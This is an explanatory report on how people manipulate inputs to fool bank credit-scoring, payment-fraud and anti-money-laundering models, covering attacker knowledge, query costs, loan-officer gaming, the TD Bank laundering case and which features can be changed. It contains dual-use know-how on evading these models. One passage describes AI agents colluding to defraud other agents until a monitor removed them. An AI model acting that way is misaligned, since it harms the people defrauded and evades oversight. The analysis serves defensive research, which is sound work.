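# Manipulating Customer Data and Transactions to Fool Credit, Fraud and Anti-Money-Laundering Models

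## How banks turn customer data and payments into scores

Banks, card companies and online lenders use statistical models to decide who may borrow, which payments to stop and which accounts to investigate for money laundering. A model takes in a record, such as a loan application or a card payment, and returns a score that estimates how likely the record is to end in default or involve a crime. Much of the record comes from the person applying or paying, and some of these people profit from a wrong score. An applicant can overstate their income, and a thief can choose an amount that resembles the victim's usual spending. Researchers study such manipulation in a field called adversarial machine learning, which they often shorten to AML. From here on, AML means anti-money laundering, as it does in banking.

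Scoring models of this kind are common. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 57% of surveyed financial firms were at least piloting AI for fraud detection, and 54% were doing so for credit risk. Fewer had live systems.

### A loan application

Lenders use data from several sources to make a loan decision. The applicant states their income, employer, address and the purpose of the loan, and the lender may check some of this against payslips or bank statements. A credit bureau, which pools repayment records from many lenders, supplies the applicant's open debts, late payments and recent applications for credit. If the applicant already banks with the lender, the lender adds its own data, such as monthly salary payments and the age of the account.

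The model converts these facts into a probability of default, which the lender compares with a cut-off. A sensible cut-off depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose the lender earns €500 on a repaid loan and loses €6,000 on a default. If the probability of default is p, lending is profitable on average when 500 × (1 − p) exceeds 6,000 × p, which means p must be below 500/6,500, or about 7.7%. Refusing a sound borrower costs this lender €500, a twelfth of the cost of a bad loan, though the refused applicant may lose much more.

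People still make many of these decisions. In *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the European Central Bank (ECB) collected accounts from 13 banks it supervises. Their credit-scoring models supported human decision-makers, though decisions on small retail loans were sometimes automatic. The banks disagreed on what human involvement meant, and in some cases it meant only explaining a decision to a customer who asked.

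The lender learns whether the score was right only after months or years, when the borrower repays or falls behind. Lenders commonly count a loan as defaulted once payments are 90 days overdue. The lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the data for its next model include outcomes only for approved borrowers.

### A card or bank payment

Banks have far less time to score a payment. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) uses two datasets of real online transfers from a banking group. The raw record of a transfer includes the user's identifier, the amount, the time, the payee's account number and country, and the IP address of the connection. The customer, or a thief with the customer's credentials, chooses the amount, time and payee, while the IP address comes from the connection. In a card payment,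 the merchant's side adds the shop's identity and type.

Before scoring, the bank combines this record with earlier payments into aggregated features: the number of payments in the past hour, day or month, their total and mean, the distance of the new amount from the customer's mean, and whether the payee is new. If a customer who has made 20 payments averaging €60 in the past 30 days sends €900 to a new payee, the 30-day count rises to 21, the total from €1,200 to €2,100 and the mean from €60 to €100, and the new-payee feature switches to yes. Manipulating the features is harder for an attacker outside the bank because each payment changes many of them at once and the attacker can't submit them directly.

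*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the live version of this sequence at the payments group Ant International. A feature platform computes the features of the current card payment and fetches the histories of the user, the card and the device. Fetching the histories alone typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. A model service then returns a score, on average in 47 milliseconds, and a strategy platform combines it with the active rules and an intervention budget to issue the decision. The whole sequence must finish within 250 milliseconds, and Ant computes its data on links between users in advance. In the company's trial, the budget allowed intervention in 0.5% of payments, so the decision on a payment depended largely on its rank among the others and not on its score alone.

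A bank usually learns that a payment was fraudulent when the customer notices an unfamiliar charge and disputes it. For cards, a successful dispute leads to a chargeback, which reverses the payment, often weeks later. Han and colleagues counted financial records received up to 25 October 2026 for payments made up to 14 October, so the latest payments had eleven days to produce a chargeback. The totals probably miss some late disputes, but this applies to all the compared models. The fraud label can also be wrong, since a buyer may dispute a genuine purchase. When the bank stops a payment, it can confirm the fraud only by asking the customer.

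When a bank misses a fraud, the customer, the merchant or the bank loses the amount of the payment, and the dispute takes work to resolve. Wrongly stopping a payment loses a sale and annoys the customer. This second loss is smaller each time but can occur far more often.

### Anti-money-laundering monitoring

A single payment seldom reveals laundering, so the bank looks at an account's activity over weeks or months. It starts with a file created when the account was opened and partly filled in by the customer, which lists an occupation or line of business, a firm's owners and the expected turnover. The customer then makes the outgoing payments, and other people make many of the incoming ones. The bank generally can't see what happens to money after it moves to another institution.

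Banks use rules for much of the first sorting of transactions. A simple rule raises an alert when cash deposits exceed a set sum within a set number of days. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) says older rule-based systems produce more false alerts than compliance teams can handle. Models can rank those alerts, or search the network of accounts for patterns such as a fan-out, in which one account pays many, and a cycle, in which money returns to where it started. An earlier study cited in the paper used a graph neural network, which combines information along the links between accounts, to filter the alerts from a rule-based system. It removed more than 33% of the false alerts and kept 98.8% of the true ones.

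An analyst checks each remaining alert against the customer's file and either closes or escalates it. After an escalation, the bank may send a suspicious activity report to the national financial intelligence unit, which collects such reports. The report expresses only a suspicion, and the bank often hears nothing more about it. A court may settle the matter years later, or never. Without confirmed outcomes, banks tend to train their models on the analysts' decisions, and laundering that never raised an alert is recorded as legitimate.

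Errors also have different consequences in anti-money-laundering. A false alert takes up analysts' time, and sometimes an innocent customer loses access to an account. A missed launderer takes no money from the bank, which may even earn fees on the payments. The bank faces fines and damage to its reputation if the authorities find out, while the victims of the underlying crime bear the rest of the harm.

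### The models in use

Most of the evidence suggests that deployed systems use decision trees. Gradient boosting, the most popular technique, builds a long series of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. It suits tables that mix amounts, counts and categories. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that the 13 banks in the ECB workshops mainly used tree-based models for both credit scoring and fraud detection, and used neural networks mainly for fraud detection. They warn against generalising from this sample. A larger British survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), offers limited support. Gradient boosting made up 32% of all reported AI uses and transformers 10%, but those figures cover every business area, not just scoring.

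None of the 13 European banks lets its models keep learning after deployment, so a model's behaviour changes only when the bank installs a retrained version.

The main new models are transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. They can read a customer's events in sequence, which reduces the need for hand-made aggregates. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the digital bank Revolut trained one on 24 billion events from 26 million users and adapted it to tasks including credit scoring and fraud detection. The model's inputs include payments, taps inside the app, messages from the bank and the date of the customer's first top-up. *CADENCE* (2026) lists similar work at Visa, Nubank and the fraud-detection company Featurespace. Published models are not always deployed. Visa's was still on its way to full production when *TREASURE* (2025) compared it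 offline with the system in use. Ant's transformer did make live decisions, in a randomised trial from August 2026. The company says the transformer's overall loss rate was 37.88% below that of its gradient-boosted trees, but it withheld much of the design, and outsiders cannot check the figure.

### Why accuracy misleads

Fraud is rare because nearly all customers are honest and nearly all their payments are routine. Even a stolen card usually has a long genuine history before the thief's few purchases. Carminati and colleagues say fraud usually makes up 0.1% to 1% of banking datasets. Their data had been cleaned of real fraud, and they added synthetic cases until these were about 1% of the total. Shahbazi and colleagues used a fully synthetic dataset in which 5,177 of 5,078,345 transfers, or 0.10%, were illicit.

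Suppose that 100,000 payments include 100 frauds. A program that approves everything is right 99,900 times, an accuracy of 99.9%, but catches no fraud. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of stopped payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of all frauds that the bank stops. The table shows what happens when an invented model ranks the payments by risk and the bank stops more and more of them, starting with the riskiest.

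| Payments stopped | Frauds among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 99.90% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% | 99.86% |
| 500 | 60 | 12% | 60% | 99.52% |
| 2,000 | 80 | 4% | 80% | 98.06% |

Accuracy falls at every step even though the bank catches more fraud. Which row the bank should choose depends on how much a missed fraud costs compared with a false alarm.

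To compare models without fixing a cut-off, researchers plot precision against recall at all cut-offs and measure the area under the curve, the PR-AUC. A perfect ranking scores 1. Average precision, a common way to compute it, multiplies each gain in recall by the precision reached at that point and adds up the products:

AP = Σ (Rⱼ − Rⱼ₋₁) × Pⱼ

Here Rⱼ and Pⱼ are recall and precision after the j-th group of payments. For the table, 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.12 + 0.20 × 0.04 gives 0.134, and the last 20 frauds, scattered among the other 98,000 payments, add almost nothing. A random ranking would score about 0.001, the share of fraud in the data, so a PR-AUC that looks low may be far better than chance. On the synthetic laundering data of Shahbazi and colleagues, gradient boosting reached 0.385 and the best graph network 0.649.

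The area under the ROC curve, another popular measure, is the probability that a random fraud scores higher than a random genuine payment. It can be very high even when precision is modest. On a synthetic card dataset from IBM, Ant's transformer scored 0.9966 on this measure but 0.383 on average precision.

Live systems face harder conditions than most experiments. Ant's transformer placed 83% of the frauds among the riskiest 0.5% of payments on the IBM data, but 30% on live traffic, where the company's gradient-boosted trees placed 7%. Real fraud rates can also be lower than those in experiments. The EBA (2025), the European Union's banking authority, put payment fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024 at about 0.002% of the value of all transactions, or €4.2 billion. The Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) gives a rate by number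 of payments, which is closer to how the datasets count. It reports that fraud made up around 0.01% of card payments in Cyprus, a small country with little fraud. At that rate, the third row of the table would contain 6 caught frauds and still about 440 false alarms, so that row's precision would drop from 12% to 1.3% with the same model.

### Names for attacks and attackers

An adversarial example is a record that someone has deliberately altered so that a model scores it wrongly, such as a fraudulent transfer with an amount chosen to look ordinary for the victim. Evasion means feeding altered inputs to a trained model, as when a borrower leaves a debt off the form and clears the cut-off. Poisoning means placing records in the data that will train the next version of the model. For example, accomplices may make harmless payments in an unusual pattern so that the bank records the pattern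 as legitimate. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats evasion and poisoning as separate classes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

Attackers who cannot inspect the target model may train a surrogate model, which imitates it, and test their attacks on that. A fraud ring, for example, might train one on transactions leaked from another bank. The method relies on transferability, the tendency of inputs that fool one model to fool another.

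An attacker with white-box access knows the whole model, like a bank employee who has copied its data, code and parameters. An attacker with grey-box access knows part of it, like a former contractor who remembers how the bank computes its features but has no copy of the model. An attacker with black-box access knows nothing about the model's inner workings, like a card thief who sees only whether a payment goes through.

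The term "black-box" describes different kinds of attack in different papers. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) uses it for an attacker who probes the model many times and infers its behaviour from the answers, at the risk of having cards blocked. Carminati and colleagues use it for an attacker who never probes the bank's model but has a month of the victim's transactions and a dataset from elsewhere. Success rates from the two settings are therefore not directly comparable.

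A wrong score is also not enough to complete a crime. The loan applicant still has to pass an identity check, and the thief has to get through the bank's login and authentication and then move the money out before anyone reverses the payment. People are involved in many of the decisions too. In the Bank of England survey, only 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous. Ten of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops used AI for fraud detection, and all ten kept people involved, although for some that meant a review after a customer complained. The EBA found that strong customer authentication, which requires two independent proofs of identity from the payer, remains effective against the frauds it was designed for. It also found a rise in the manipulation of payers, in which a criminal persuades the genuine account holder, who can pass every identity check, to send the money.

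## Who could manipulate the inputs, and what they know

A borrower who leaves a debt off a loan form and a launderer who moves money through forty accounts both manipulate the data a bank's models use, but they have different goals, control different inputs and know different amounts about the model. The launderer may also lose more if the bank refuses them, since a network that took a year to build could become useless, while a refused borrower loses an afternoon.

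### From loan applicants to bank staff

The least ambitious actor is a loan applicant who overstates their income or leaves out a debt to get a single loan, which they usually intend to repay. They know their own finances better than the lender does but know almost nothing about the model. They can't control what the lender learns from other sources, such as a credit bureau that may list the omitted debt.

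A first-party fraudster applies for credit with no intention of repaying. The whole loan is profit, so it is worth spending time on preparation, for instance by keeping an account in good order for a year before asking for a large credit limit. The lender may never recognise the fraud, because an unpaid loan looks much the same in its records whether the borrower lost a job or planned to disappear.

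A criminal who has taken over an account wants to move the victim's money out before anyone notices. Carminati and colleagues modelled two versions of this crime. In the first, the criminal steals login details by phishing and connects from their own device, so the bank sees an unfamiliar connection. In the second, the criminal infects the victim's device with a Trojan, a program that hides its purpose, and hijacks a transfer the victim is making, so the payment comes from the victim's usual address and session. A thief with only a stolen card number cannot see the victim's account or past payments.

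A ring can run dozens of synthetic identities and compare how lenders treat them. It also creates each identity's history from the first payment onward. A merchant who joins the ring gives it control over inputs that a card thief can't change. Some card-fraud models use features computed for each payment terminal, and *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers would have to control the terminal to manipulate these features.

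Professional launderers move other criminals' money for a fee, through mules and shell companies. *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026), which covers 13 categories of attack on retail and corporate accounts, lists structuring and mule accounts among the crimes that can be detected only by looking at how transactions, accounts or time periods relate to one another. To avoid detection, a launderer therefore has to manage the whole pattern, and each added account gives them control over more of it.

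Insiders can change the data directly. A loan officer enters the applicant's figures. A branch employee opens accounts, fills in reports and may know the thresholds that trigger alerts. Someone at a data supplier, such as a credit bureau, could alter a record that many lenders use, without contacting them.

| Actor | Goal | Inputs within reach | Knowledge of the model | Feedback | Budget and scale |
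|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant who shades the truth | One loan, or a better rate | Statements on the form | Hearsay, reasons given for refusals | Approval or refusal, in minutes or days | Very little; a few applications |
| First-party fraudster | Loan money, never repaid | The form and their own account history | Hearsay and past applications | Approval, refusal or a credit limit | Months of preparation; a few lenders |
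| Account-takeover criminal | The victim's balance or card limit | Amount, time, payee; sometimes the device | General principles | Payment passes or fails; a block may come later | Price of each card or login; up to thousands of victims |
| Ring with synthetic identities | Many loans and card limits | Nearly the whole record of each identity | Comparison of many outcomes | Approvals and refusals across identities | Months per identity; dozens or hundreds |
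| Colluding merchant | A share of the proceeds | Sales and terminal history | Its own disputes and chargebacks | Chargebacks, often weeks later | A business that it can lose; many cards |
| Professional launderer | Money moved without an alert | Payments among many accounts, customer files | Published warning signs, tips from staff | Silence, or a closed account after months | A cut of large sums; many mules |
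| Loan officer | A bonus | Every field the officer types in | The input screen and repeated use | A rating, at once | Almost free; hundreds of loans a year at most |
| Branch employee | Bribes | Account openings, reports to authorities | Internal procedures | Alerts and warnings from colleagues | A job and a prison term at risk; hundreds of accounts |
| Data supplier's employee | Bribes or a favour | Records delivered to lenders | Meaning of the delivered fields | Little, unless a borrower reports back | A job at risk; potentially many lenders |

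### Five parts of an attacker's knowledge

Carminati and colleagues describe what an attacker knows with five terms:

Θ = (D, X, f, w, H)

Carminati and colleagues described an attacker's knowledge in five parts: the training data (D); the feature set (X), including how the bank aggregates payments into features; the learning algorithm and the loss function it minimises (f); the trained parameters and settings (w); and the victim's past transactions (H). They added H to an older scheme because an attacker can't compute the aggregated features of a new payment without the earlier payments. They then defined four attackers.

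| Part of the tuple | White-box | Black-box with data | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, training data | all | all | none | none |
| X, feature set | all | none | all | none |
| f, learning algorithm | all | none | none | none |
| w, trained parameters | all | none | none | none |
| H, victim's past transactions | all | all | one month | one month |

Even the black-box attacker needs a dataset from elsewhere to train a surrogate model. Carminati and colleagues consider this the hardest of their assumptions to meet, because banks rarely release data. A banking Trojan can supply the victim's transaction history and the ability to make payments. Among users with more than five payments a month, the median was only 11 a month.

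Applicants and first-party fraudsters know all of H, because it is their own history, and can guess parts of X. A criminal with a Trojan can read H in the victim's banking app. Card thieves seldom have H and may not care that they lack it. *FRAUD-RLA* cites earlier research in which most fraudsters seem to ignore the cardholder's habits before their first fraud on a new stolen card.

A ring knows H for every identity it has built, and its list of approvals and refusals is a small, crude substitute for D. A launderer knows the payments on the mules' accounts but not those of the ordinary customers the bank compares them with. A loan officer sees much of X on the screen. An attacker would need access to the bank's model files to know f and w as well. Carminati and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a bank intern with this access.

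Defenders disagree about how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. Security researchers traditionally assume the attacker knows everything, because secrets leak. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi and colleagues accept that a skilful attacker could extract any secret, for instance by deceiving staff, but doubt that anyone could do so often enough to threaten the whole system. Their attacker knows how the bank designs its features but not w, which changes over time. Carminati and colleagues still include a white-box attacker, who has complete knowledge of the system, as a worst case. In their experiment, extra knowledge made little difference to the attacker's success until the attacker knew everything.

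### What a query costs

An attacker who doesn't know the model's weights, w, can still submit inputs and observe the responses. Each query uses up a stolen or cloned card for a card thief, an identity for a fraud ring, or an account in somebody's name for a launderer. The response is generally a yes or a no, without the score.

Suppose each payment on a stolen card passes with probability q, and the bank blocks the card at the first failure. The expected number of successful payments per card is q / (1 − q), which is 4 if q is 0.8 and 9 if q is 0.9. A thief who learned enough about the model to raise q from 0.8 to 0.9 would therefore more than double the proceeds of each card. But if the learning uses up ten cards on test payments too small to be worth anything, the thief gives up 40 useful payments and needs eight more cards at the better rate to recover them. If the bank installs a retrained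 model in the meantime, the effort is wasted. *FRAUD-RLA* treats this as a trade-off between exploring and exploiting, and stresses that a card thief has no separate testing phase, because the bank scores every test as a possible fraud.

The answer may also be misleading. In their 2023 paper, Lunghi and colleagues explain that human investigators often examine suspicious payments and block the card later, so an approval doesn't prove that a payment looked genuine. Each card also has its own history, so a payment that passes on one card may fail on another. Automatic checks limit how quickly a thief can try different payments. An attacker with an unlimited supply of cards could use each one once and finish before the model changed. The paper does not establish how many cards an attacker would need for the threat to be realistic.

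Each loan application a person submits to test a lender's model can hurt the next one, because credit bureau files list recent applications. Someone who tries five lenders in a week may have a worse record at the fifth than at the first.

Launderers get the least information. To a launderer, an account that raised no alert looks the same as one whose alert is waiting for an analyst, and many countries forbid banks to tell customers about suspicious activity reports. One launderer compared banks instead of testing their models. The US Justice Department said he tried many financial institutions, found TD Bank's policies the most permissive, and took most of his money there.

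### Loan officers who tried again

Insiders can avoid most of these costs. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank's 5,634 loan officers typed in each applicant's data and received a rating from 1 (best) to 24. If the rating missed the cut-off, the system rejected the loan. The officer could not overrule the rejection but could change the data and request a new rating.

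The loan officers had a reason to do this because the bank paid them a bonus of up to 25% of salary that depended on the volume and terms of new loans but not on defaults. The bank's official records kept only the last attempt for each application, but one risk-management system archived all 442,255 attempts, an average of 1.83 per application. Officers were generally unaware of it.

At first the cut-off was 14. Officers made an average of 2.09 attempts for applications that initially scored 14 and 3.23 for those that scored 15. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off to 11 because of the financial crisis, while sales targets stayed the same. The jump in attempts moved too, with an average of 1.93 at 11 and 2.76 at 12.

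In one case, an officer entered a request for €4,000 with €23,000 of existing debts and a monthly income of €1,900. The application was rated 12, one notch short of the 11 needed to pass. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which brought the rating to 11. The officer then manually rejected the loan and corrected the debts to €19,000. The application failed again, so the officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

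The model behind the rating was simple. It added up five scores, from the credit bureau, the customer's personal characteristics, any existing account, any existing loan, and a financial section on income, costs, assets and debts. With a constant α, the probability of default was

PD = 1 / (1 + exp(α + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅))

Only the financial score changed significantly between the first and last attempts. It rose by 0.188 on average for applications that had initially failed and by 0.003 for those that had passed. Since exp(−0.188) is about 0.83, the average change for the initially failed applications lowered their estimated odds of default by about 17%. Officers made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account activity that officers could not edit.

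Some repeated attempts were surely honest corrections, but honest corrections alone should not make loans with many attempts default more often than others with the same final rating. Under the old cut-off, 12.15% of loans at rating 14 defaulted within a year if the officer had made more than two attempts, against 7.09% after one or two. At rating 12, two notches clear of the cut-off, the gap was only half a percentage point. Quick retries predicted more defaults, as did reductions in debts and costs. An officer can leave out a debt more easily than add income, which needs a document.

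The default rates don't show who supplied the false figure. An applicant might have reported a smaller debt after the first refusal. But the officers probably played a part, because those with few recent sales made more attempts. In the journal version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) found that low-performing officers manipulated more towards the end of the year, and estimated that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

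Removing human judgement did not solve the problem. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013) describes an experiment in which another bank moved some small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay by volume. Lending rose by 31% and the likelihood of default by 28%, partly because officers used their discretion. The officers in the European study had no discretion over the decision, so they manipulated the inputs instead. They didn't need to know f or w, because each attempt took almost no effort and gave them a rating immediately.

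### Bribed branch staff

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiracy to commit money laundering and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), three networks moved over $670 million through the bank's accounts between 2019 and 2023. One of them moved more than $470 million from January 2018 to February 2021 and gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 moved.

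A former assistant manager of a Manhattan branch pleaded guilty in January 2026. He processed about 1,680 bank checks for the network, worth some $92 million, and accepted over $11,000 in gift cards. Cash deposits above $10,000 funded nearly all the checks. US banks must report such deposits to the government and name the person who makes them. The Justice Department's *TD Bank Insider Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Money Laundering* says that he knew who made the deposits but never entered the name. Without that name, a system that grouped deposits by depositor could not have linked them.

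The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *TD Bank Insider Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Colombian ATM Money Laundering Scheme* reports that an employee in New Jersey opened dozens of accounts for shell companies, often with no customer present. He charged roughly $500 to $2,500 to register a company and open its account. The accounts had over 600 debit cards, which the laundering network used for more than 120,000 withdrawals in Colombia, averaging a little over $200 each. American Banker's *Ex-TD employee pleads guilty to helping move $26M to Colombia* reports that at least three former TD employees have admitted crimes that helped move dirty money.

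The launderers at TD Bank didn't have to fool a good model, because the bank left 92% of its transaction volume outside automatic monitoring from January 2018 to April 2024. On some days the leader of the largest network deposited more than $1 million in cash. The case is better evidence of what evasion costs than of how launderers fool models. A launderer who can buy a false report with gift cards has little reason to pay for leaked data and a programmer.

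### Whether real attackers optimise

Most published attacks follow the model's gradient, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in each input. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, asked whether criminals do this. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company's working detector of phishing websites, which had been uncertain about some 9,000 pages in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the others, the team found tricks that attackers have used for decades.

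In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with few queries, skill and labour mattered more than computation. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on expertise alone. The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so using fewer queries may have taken more working time. Researchers seldom account for such effort. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave any cost in money, and none included labour.

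This evidence applies only loosely to banks. Banks have reasons not to publicise a successful fraud, and a payment that fools both the model and the customer stays in the records as legitimate. The phishing sample included only pages on which the detector was uncertain, so it excluded any attack that the detector confidently classed as legitimate. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation with the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

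An attacker can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who changes an input at random, keeps the best version and repeats. The attack in *FRAUD-RLA* uses reinforcement learning, a method of learning from rewards, and needs only the bank's approvals and refusals. The European loan officers did something similar by hand when they edited debt figures until the rating passed. Practitioners at the 2022 seminar that prompted the Apruzzese paper said "Real attackers guess", and guessing can be enough when answers are quick and free.

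### AI tools and attackers' skill

The broader claim that criminals don't use machine learning at all is harder to defend in 2026. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) matches the stages of a fraud, from planning and reconnaissance to evasion and scaling, with a catalogue of malicious uses of language models. Analysts already use the catalogue in threat-intelligence reports, and it includes help with evading anomaly detection. The inclusion of this technique suggests that analysts take it seriously, but doesn't show how often criminals use it against banks.

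*When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) simulated a more autonomous form of fraud, in which AI agents worked together to defraud other AI agents on a social platform. When a monitoring model read the public posts and removed suspicious accounts, one measure of the fraudsters' success fell from 15.0% to 3.0%. The monitor caught about three-quarters of the malicious agents and wrongly flagged none of the others. Because the agents were persuading other programs, the results are evidence of what the agents could do, not of what happens to bank customers. The simulation also did not include a bank's scoring models.

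Manipulation of payers is on the rise, and fluent, cheap text would help criminals do it. But official fraud statistics don't show which software criminals used, because the EBA's categories describe only how they got the money moved.

AI tools could change some of the five parts of the knowledge tuple more than others. A coding assistant can help someone without training build a surrogate or adapt a published attack, and other tools can forge documents and faces. These tools don't supply a bank's training data, its model's parameters or the victim's past payments, and the attacker still loses a card with each failed query. They should therefore help a fraud ring or launderer with many accounts and no programmer more than they help a lone card thief.

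## Which attributes can be changed, and at what cost

Knowing how a model scores records helps an attacker little unless they can produce a record that scores well. A 22-year-old with no savings may know that a lender's model gives higher scores to 50-year-olds who have paid off a mortgage, but can't become one before applying. The feasible set contains all the versions of a record that an attacker could bring about in the real world, and each version has a manipulation cost in money, time or risk. The feasible set and the costs depend on where the bank gets each input and how the bank checks it, so the same false income may need no preparation at one lender and months of it at another.

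### Six kinds of input

Customers freely choose some inputs, such as the amount of a transfer or the term of a loan. Changing these costs nothing up front but may reduce what the attacker gets. A thief who cuts a transfer from €2,000 to €200 to avoid a block gives up €1,800.

Attackers can replace other inputs for a price, including the device, the email address and the network location. Whether this helps depends on what the bank measures. A new phone may have a more favourable device type, but the bank has never seen it, so a feature that counts the days since the phone first logged in becomes less favourable. A new email address has the same drawback if the bank checks its age.

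How hard it is to lie on a loan form depends on what the lender checks. If nobody checks the applicant's income, falsifying it takes no extra effort. If the lender asks for a payslip, the attacker has to forge one. If the lender reads the salary from the applicant's current account, someone has to pay that salary in for several months. The purpose of a loan is harder to check, because the borrower can spend the money differently after receiving it.

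Account age and repayment records accumulate over time, and spending money doesn't make an account older. Other organisations hold some of the record, such as the credit bureau file, which a borrower can change only indirectly, for instance by repaying a debt and waiting for the creditor to report it. A customer can't change their recorded date of birth once the bank has verified their identity.

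The table gives examples from each area, with the usual check after each input. Few institutions use every check on every customer.

| How the input can change | Credit | Payment fraud | AML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely chosen | Loan amount and term. Check: affordability limits | Amount, time, payee. Check: payment limits and comparison with past payments | Amount, date and route of a transfer. Check: reporting thresholds and alert rules |
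| Replaceable for a price | Email address, phone number. Check: confirmation code and search for reuse by other applicants | Device, network location. Check: device recognition and a second proof of identity | Receiving account, shell company. Check: ownership records and search for shared addresses or devices |
| Stated but open to checking | Income, employer, loan purpose. Check: payslips, account data or a call to the employer | Reason for the payment. Check: questions to the payer | Line of business, expected turnover, source of funds. Check: invoices, accounts and actual turnover |
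| Accumulated over time | Repayment record, years as a customer. Check: the lender's own records | Account age, familiar payees. Check: the bank's own logs | Account age, usual turnover. Check: comparison with the stated business |
| Held by others | Credit bureau file. Check: direct delivery from the bureau | Merchant type, a terminal's past sales. Check: review by the merchant's bank | Counterparties' payments. Check: inquiries to their banks |
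| Fixed once verified | Date of birth. Check: identity document or official register | Account holder's identity. Check: the file from account opening | Owner's date of birth, company's founding date. Check: identity document and company register |

Banks also compute some fields themselves. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) gives as examples a customer's past borrowing and the discount on an online purchase. Like a payment's aggregated features, these values change only when the underlying data change. An applicant can raise their total past borrowing only by taking out real loans, but can lower their debt-to-income ratio just by overstating their income.

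### Why "immutable" depends on the attacker

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) lists device data and self-reported income among the features attackers can often manipulate, and date of birth and account age among those they can't. This division is reasonable for someone applying in their own name, but not for several of the actors who attack banks.

A ring that builds a synthetic identity chooses the name, date of birth and address together, before the lender sees any of them. Once the identity is verified, the ring cannot change its date of birth, but it can abandon that identity and start another. If it builds 30 identities and 10 pass the lender's check, it continues with those 10. The ring pays for each identity as a whole, so a favourable date of birth costs no more than an unfavourable one.

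Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Releases AI and Deepfakes Horizon Scan* (2026) summarizes a report by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international anti-money-laundering standards. According to the summary, criminals combine real and fabricated data into identities that can open accounts. Official databases can confirm the real data. Attributes that build up over time are harder to fake. A new identity starts with an empty credit bureau file and a new account, so a fraud ring has to wait, borrow small sums and repay them. The ring can do this for many identities in parallel, but that doesn't shorten the time each one takes.

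A criminal who takes over an account gets the victim's verified date of birth, ten-year-old account, clean repayment record and list of familiar payees. These attributes would be nearly impossible to fake, and they cost the thief only the price of the login. The thief doesn't get the victim's device, unless the attack runs on it, as in the Trojan scenario of Carminati and colleagues. The victim's habits also constrain the thief. A €3,000 transfer may be ordinary on a new account, but it stands out on the account of someone who has never sent more than €200.

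A single price for changing "the device" can mislead, because the phrase covers different tasks. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) estimate that changing the device type costs an attacker $0.10, since software can do it. That is plausible for a field with values such as "mobile" and "desktop", but the estimate doesn't cover making the bank recognise the device as the victim's own phone.

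Launderers obtain old accounts by recruiting mules, who have genuine dates of birth and account histories. Launderers can't change these attributes in a mule's record, but they can choose which mules to recruit. Insiders such as the European loan officers can overwrite more of the record.

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, use "immutable" in another sense, for features that either cannot change or should not change for ethical or practical reasons. They argue that an attack should not alter an applicant's gender or age to influence a loan decision, because this would exhibit bias. This ethical restriction makes sense when a researcher is choosing which changes to recommend to a refused applicant. But a fraudster with a false identity document has no reason to follow it, so a security test that excludes such changes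 could miss an attack that works.

### When one change forces another

Inputs also depend on one another. In the records of Lending Club, a US platform for loans between individuals, the monthly instalment follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the term t in months:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A $10,000 loan at 1% interest a month has a monthly instalment of $332.14 over 36 months, or $222.44 over 60. A record of this loan that lists a 60-month term with the $332.14 instalment is inconsistent, and a simple check would reject it before the model scored it.

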